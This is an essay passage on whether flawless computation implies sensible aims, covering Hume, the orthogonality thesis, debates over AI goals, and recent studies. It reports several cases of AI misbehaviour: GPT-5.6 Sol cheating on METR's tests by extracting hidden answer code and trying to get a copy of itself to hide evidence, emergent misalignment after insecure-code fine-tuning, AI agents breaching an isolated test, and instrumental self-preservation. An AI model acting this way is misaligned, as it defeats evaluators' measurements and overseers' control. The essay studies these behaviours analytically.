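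Developers can give this training because mathematics has answers that a program can check. They give a model many problems and adjust its weights to make successful reasoning more likely. This is a much more powerful version of testing a circuit and keeping the truth table that passes. It improves performance on the kinds of problems tested and sometimes on others, since mathematical training seems to have helped with gambles too, but improvement on other problems is not guaranteed. In Poddar and colleagues' test, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, accepted only 43 per cent of the valid syllogisms, while the ordinary version accepted 89 per cent.

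Bad results do not show that the hardware is faulty. GPT-5-nano's score on the Japanese syllogisms fell from 98.8 to 69.2 per cent when the researchers changed only the reasoning effort setting. Examining the processors during both runs would have given no reason to expect different scores.

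## Why exact operation does not settle what a system aims at

Even if developers removed every mistake described so far, so that an AI system judged syllogisms, base rates and gambles perfectly, the system might not want sensible things. Working out how to reach an end is a different task from choosing one. A perfect reasoner could still aim at something senseless, like the man who counts bricks, or at something vicious. Good reasoning would then make matters worse, since a well-planned burglary usually harms the victim more than a bungled one.

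### Hume on reason and ends

David Hume gave the classic argument for separating reason from ends in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued against the popular view that reason and passion compete and that a good person lets reason win. By "passion" he meant any desire or emotion, including calm ones.

Hume thought that we use reason to find relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to learn from experience what causes what, but that neither is enough to make anyone act. A merchant adds up his account with someone to find out how much he owes, but he would have no use for the answer if he did not care about paying. Likewise, someone who learns that a tablet cures headaches will take one only if she has a headache and wants to be rid of it.

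Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Unlike a belief, a desire, like thirst, does not represent the world, so it cannot be false. He allowed that people may loosely call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work. In both cases the fault is in the person's judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit because she wrongly thinks it is delicious, for example, will stop wanting it once she learns what it tastes like.

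If a desire involves no such mistake, reason cannot condemn it. Hume accepted that this holds even for a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Hume did not approve of such a man, but he thought that people condemn cruelty because of how they feel about it, and that reasoning alone would not lead them to condemn it.

Hume also explained why people overlook this. Some desires, such as kindness to children, are usually so calm that people mistake them for reason. A chatbot's calm tone is likewise no evidence of what it aims at, though people may easily think it is guided by reason alone because it never sounds greedy or angry.

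### One planner with two scores

A small planning program can show the same separation between exact operation and aim. A clinic has a free hour and four patients waiting. The program lists every combination of patients, discards any that would take more than 60 minutes, scores the rest and picks the one with the highest score.

| Patient | Minutes needed | Urgency, from 0 to 10 | Letters in surname |
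|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Wu | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Montgomery | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Featherstonehaugh | 30 | 1 | 17 |

Nine of the 16 combinations, including the one with no patients, fit into the hour. If the score is total urgency, the program picks Ali and Wu, who score 17. If the score is the total number of letters in the patients' surnames, it picks Montgomery and Featherstonehaugh, who score 27. Each plan is the best possible by its own score, and each leaves out exactly the patients the other includes.

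A programmer can switch from one score to the other by changing only which column the program adds up. The search through combinations, the time limit and the addition stay the same. An engineer could therefore test all three without finding out which patients the clinic will see. A faster chip or a more efficient search would let the program handle a longer waiting list, but it would help equally with either score.

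Giving the program more medical knowledge would not help either. It already has an accurate figure for how urgently Ali needs a doctor, but it scores plans by surname and does not use that figure.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) claims that almost any level of intelligence in an AI could in principle go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a position on one axis does not fix the position on the other. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

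The word "almost" covers several exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal has to be connected to the way the system makes decisions, which may take some intelligence. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis is about what is possible and does not imply that people could easily give an advanced AI whatever goal they chose.

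Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent than good planning. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, whereas Hume would have found no mistake in it. Bostrom doesn't take a side, since the man could be an excellent planner either way. Someone can therefore reject Hume's view of reason and still accept the orthogonality thesis.

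Some systems' behaviour can still be predicted if the thesis is true. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of goals. For example, if the clinic's planner could extend the session to 90 minutes, the best urgency score would rise from 17 to 20 and the best surname score from 27 to 30. It would choose the longer session with either score, so a manager who saw only that choice could not tell which score the planner was using.

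A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair where people do this. If an intelligent system can have bad aims, then intelligence does not guarantee good ones, but this does not show how often developers will build systems with bad aims.

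Another criticism concerns the system's environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that almost any intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in every environment, while the weak version holds only that each such pair is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version.

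Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a similar case. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible meets a more powerful AI that can read its code and wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the weaker one adopts its goal, and otherwise threatens to destroy the weaker AI and all the paperclips it can find. The weaker AI would normally agree, because that leads to more paperclips. So an intelligent system might not keep certain goals when it meets certain other agents. But the new goal is just the one the stronger AI happened to have, and a stronger AI that wanted staples could have imposed that goal in the same way.

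### Would an intelligent system discover what is right?

There are better reasons than exact hardware for expecting AI to have sensible aims. One is that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right and do it. Immanuel Kant thought that more rational beings would understand morality better and be more strongly moved to follow it.

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a generally intelligent system should at least be able to question its goals, because people do. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for systems that are only good at finding means to a given goal. But they think an AI able to escape human control would need a more general intelligence, one that can consider a task in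 its wider context.

Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved program for the board game Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could realize that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can have these thoughts, it ought to be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They call the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

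Häggström, a mathematician, replies that the program could consider this thought and reject it. The program needs a standard to compare two goals, and its only standard is its present goal. By that standard, keeping a promise is better than breaking it only if keeping it leads to more wins. If the number of wins is the same either way, the statement that keeping the promise is better is false. More intelligence would make the program less likely to accept false statements, including this one.

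The reply assumes that nothing is right or wrong independently of what someone wants. If there are such moral truths, the program may have another standard available. Häggström thinks that three claims must then all be true before anyone can count on it to behave well:

- Moral truths exist that do not depend on anyone's goals.
- Any sufficiently intelligent system can learn what they are.
- Any such system that knows them will act on them.

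Philosophers dispute all three. The last is doubtful even for people, since a man can be convinced that eating meat is wrong and still order a steak. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but he admits that if they were, much of his reply would fail. His reply depends on the assumption that an intelligent system could keep a goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

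Bostrom also argues that even if fully understanding the moral facts would move anyone to act on them, a system might plan very well but lack the ability to understand them fully. The true morality also might not suit us. Häggström notes that if it required maximizing pleasure, a system that obeyed it might replace human beings with some arrangement of matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

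Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, and developers could presumably build an AI that does so too. But people usually revise a goal because of something else they care about, as the chess player cares about the child. For an AI to do the same, it would have to start with some such concern, or the three claims would have to be true. Neither condition has anything to do with logic gates. If the three claims are true, they apply to any intelligent creature, including Dennett's Martians, whatever its brain is made of.

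### Aims learned from people

Another argument is that chatbots learn from human writing and then human feedback, so they should pick up human aims. This is probably the best reason to expect sensible behaviour from them, and everyday experience supports it. For example, a chatbot asked to plan a train journey to Leeds nearly always tries to do so. The argument depends on what the system learned from, so it would apply equally to a child who grew up with the same books and praise.

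Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, but warned that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model has a weaker connection to human motives, because it learns from people's writing rather than their brains. That writing includes blackmail letters, fraudulent advertisements and the speeches of villains, and a model that can continue any of these has learned a lot about bad aims as well as good ones.

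Later training can bring out bad behaviour that nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The examples contained nothing about politics or personal advice. Yet on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

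The flawed code alone did not cause this effect. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code no longer produced it. The model seems to have learned something broader from the original examples, perhaps that the assistant is the kind of character who deceives people. The fine-tuning changed the model's weights but not the kind of hardware it ran on.

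Fine-tuning spoils a model's answers to some questions more than others, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They could partly predict which answers would suffer most from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, so the outcome depends on what the model had already learned as well as on the new examples. They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's activity in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions, which may help explain how the effects of such narrow training can spread so far.

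Feedback causes a different problem when work can score highly without being good. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, met this problem in June when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

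| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

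Poor reasoning does not explain this behaviour well, since finding such loopholes takes considerable skill. The model seems instead to have acted to pass the test, while its users wanted the problem solved. That explanation may be too simple, because METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, which would make any such aim less stable than a person's settled ambition.

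OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

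Before relying on training to give a system sensible aims, we would need evidence that the system learned what its developers meant to teach and that it still acts accordingly in situations unlike those in training. A chatbot's good behavior in ordinary conversation is some evidence, but Betley and colleagues found that a little further training can change that behavior.

### Selection and coherence

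Some people expect selection to produce rational agents. Suppose a collector prefers a red stamp to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one. A dealer can charge her a pound for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original stamp back and three pounds less. Animals, companies and AI systems that waste resources like this should do worse than their rivals, so those that survive ought to have consistent preferences.

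Even if selection makes preferences consistent, they need not be sensible. The clinic's planner can never have circular preferences, because it ranks every plan by a single number, and this is true whether the number counts letters or measures urgency. The argument would need another premise about which goals selection favours.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers such a premise for living things. It calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic and says that classical decision theory merely assumes it. In evolved creatures, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is full of values from the start. This is plausible about animals, since a bee and a bat will learn different things about the same garden. But the argument connects an animal's intelligence only with its own needs, and a tapeworm's needs are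 not sensible aims from its host's point of view. An AI system is shaped by training instead of evolution, so on this argument its values would depend on what developers reward.

It is also unclear that selection makes AI systems consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

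error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A system that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias, and its average squared error of 16 is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

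Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variation between attempts. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning than usual varied more, though they were about as accurate. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were, if anything, less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

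In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their grasp of the goal improved faster than their consistency in pursuing it.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They note that a language model does not start out as an agent with a goal, and they think training it to act like one takes considerable effort. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the variation, but a system acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

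The results are evidence against assuming that a capable system must be coherent, but they are weaker evidence about its aims. A student who guesses on the hardest exam questions would give different answers on a retake, even though she wants to pass just as much. The models also date from 2025, and the tasks had clear targets that the researchers thought the training objectives matched reasonably well. Where developers specify the objective badly, the researchers expect that consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may be an example, since exploiting a test is unlikely to be a random error.

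### "Only mathematics and code"

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts about hardware, arguing that AI is only calculation and so cannot have goals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is "math – code – computers" that people build, own and control (quoted in AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He also wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

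This argument again confuses levels by assuming that whatever is missing from a description of the parts must be missing from the behaviour of the whole. The clinic's planner is mathematics and code, yet when it scores plans by surname length, it reliably fills the hour with long names. If Featherstonehaugh cancels, it switches to Ali and Montgomery, the best remaining choice by that score. It changes its means but still acts towards the same end. A toaster does not adapt in this way. If the bread jams, it heats the bread for as long as usual and burns it.

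Häggström uses "goal" in this behavioural sense, to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve. Dennett likewise thought we can say that a chess computer wants checkmate if assuming so lets us predict its moves. Andreessen may have meant that AI feels no desires. Whether any machine feels anything is a separate question, and Ali misses his appointment whatever the answer is.

Andreessen's better argument is that AI, unlike animals, has not been through billions of years of struggle for survival, so we should not expect it to share our instincts. Bostrom agrees that an artificial mind need not value survival for its own sake. But it may still have reason to stay switched on as a means to another goal, as the Go program does.

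Mathematics cannot settle whether people control AI, because that depends on how well developers' safeguards work. OpenAI said that in July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

Goals are harder to ascribe to a language model than to a chess computer. The same model can play a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in the next, and Hägele and colleagues' results suggest that it may not act consistently even within one long task. Some models may have no single goal that explains most of what they do. To find out, researchers have to vary a model's circumstances and see which results it keeps working towards, as in the example of the planner and the cancelled appointment.
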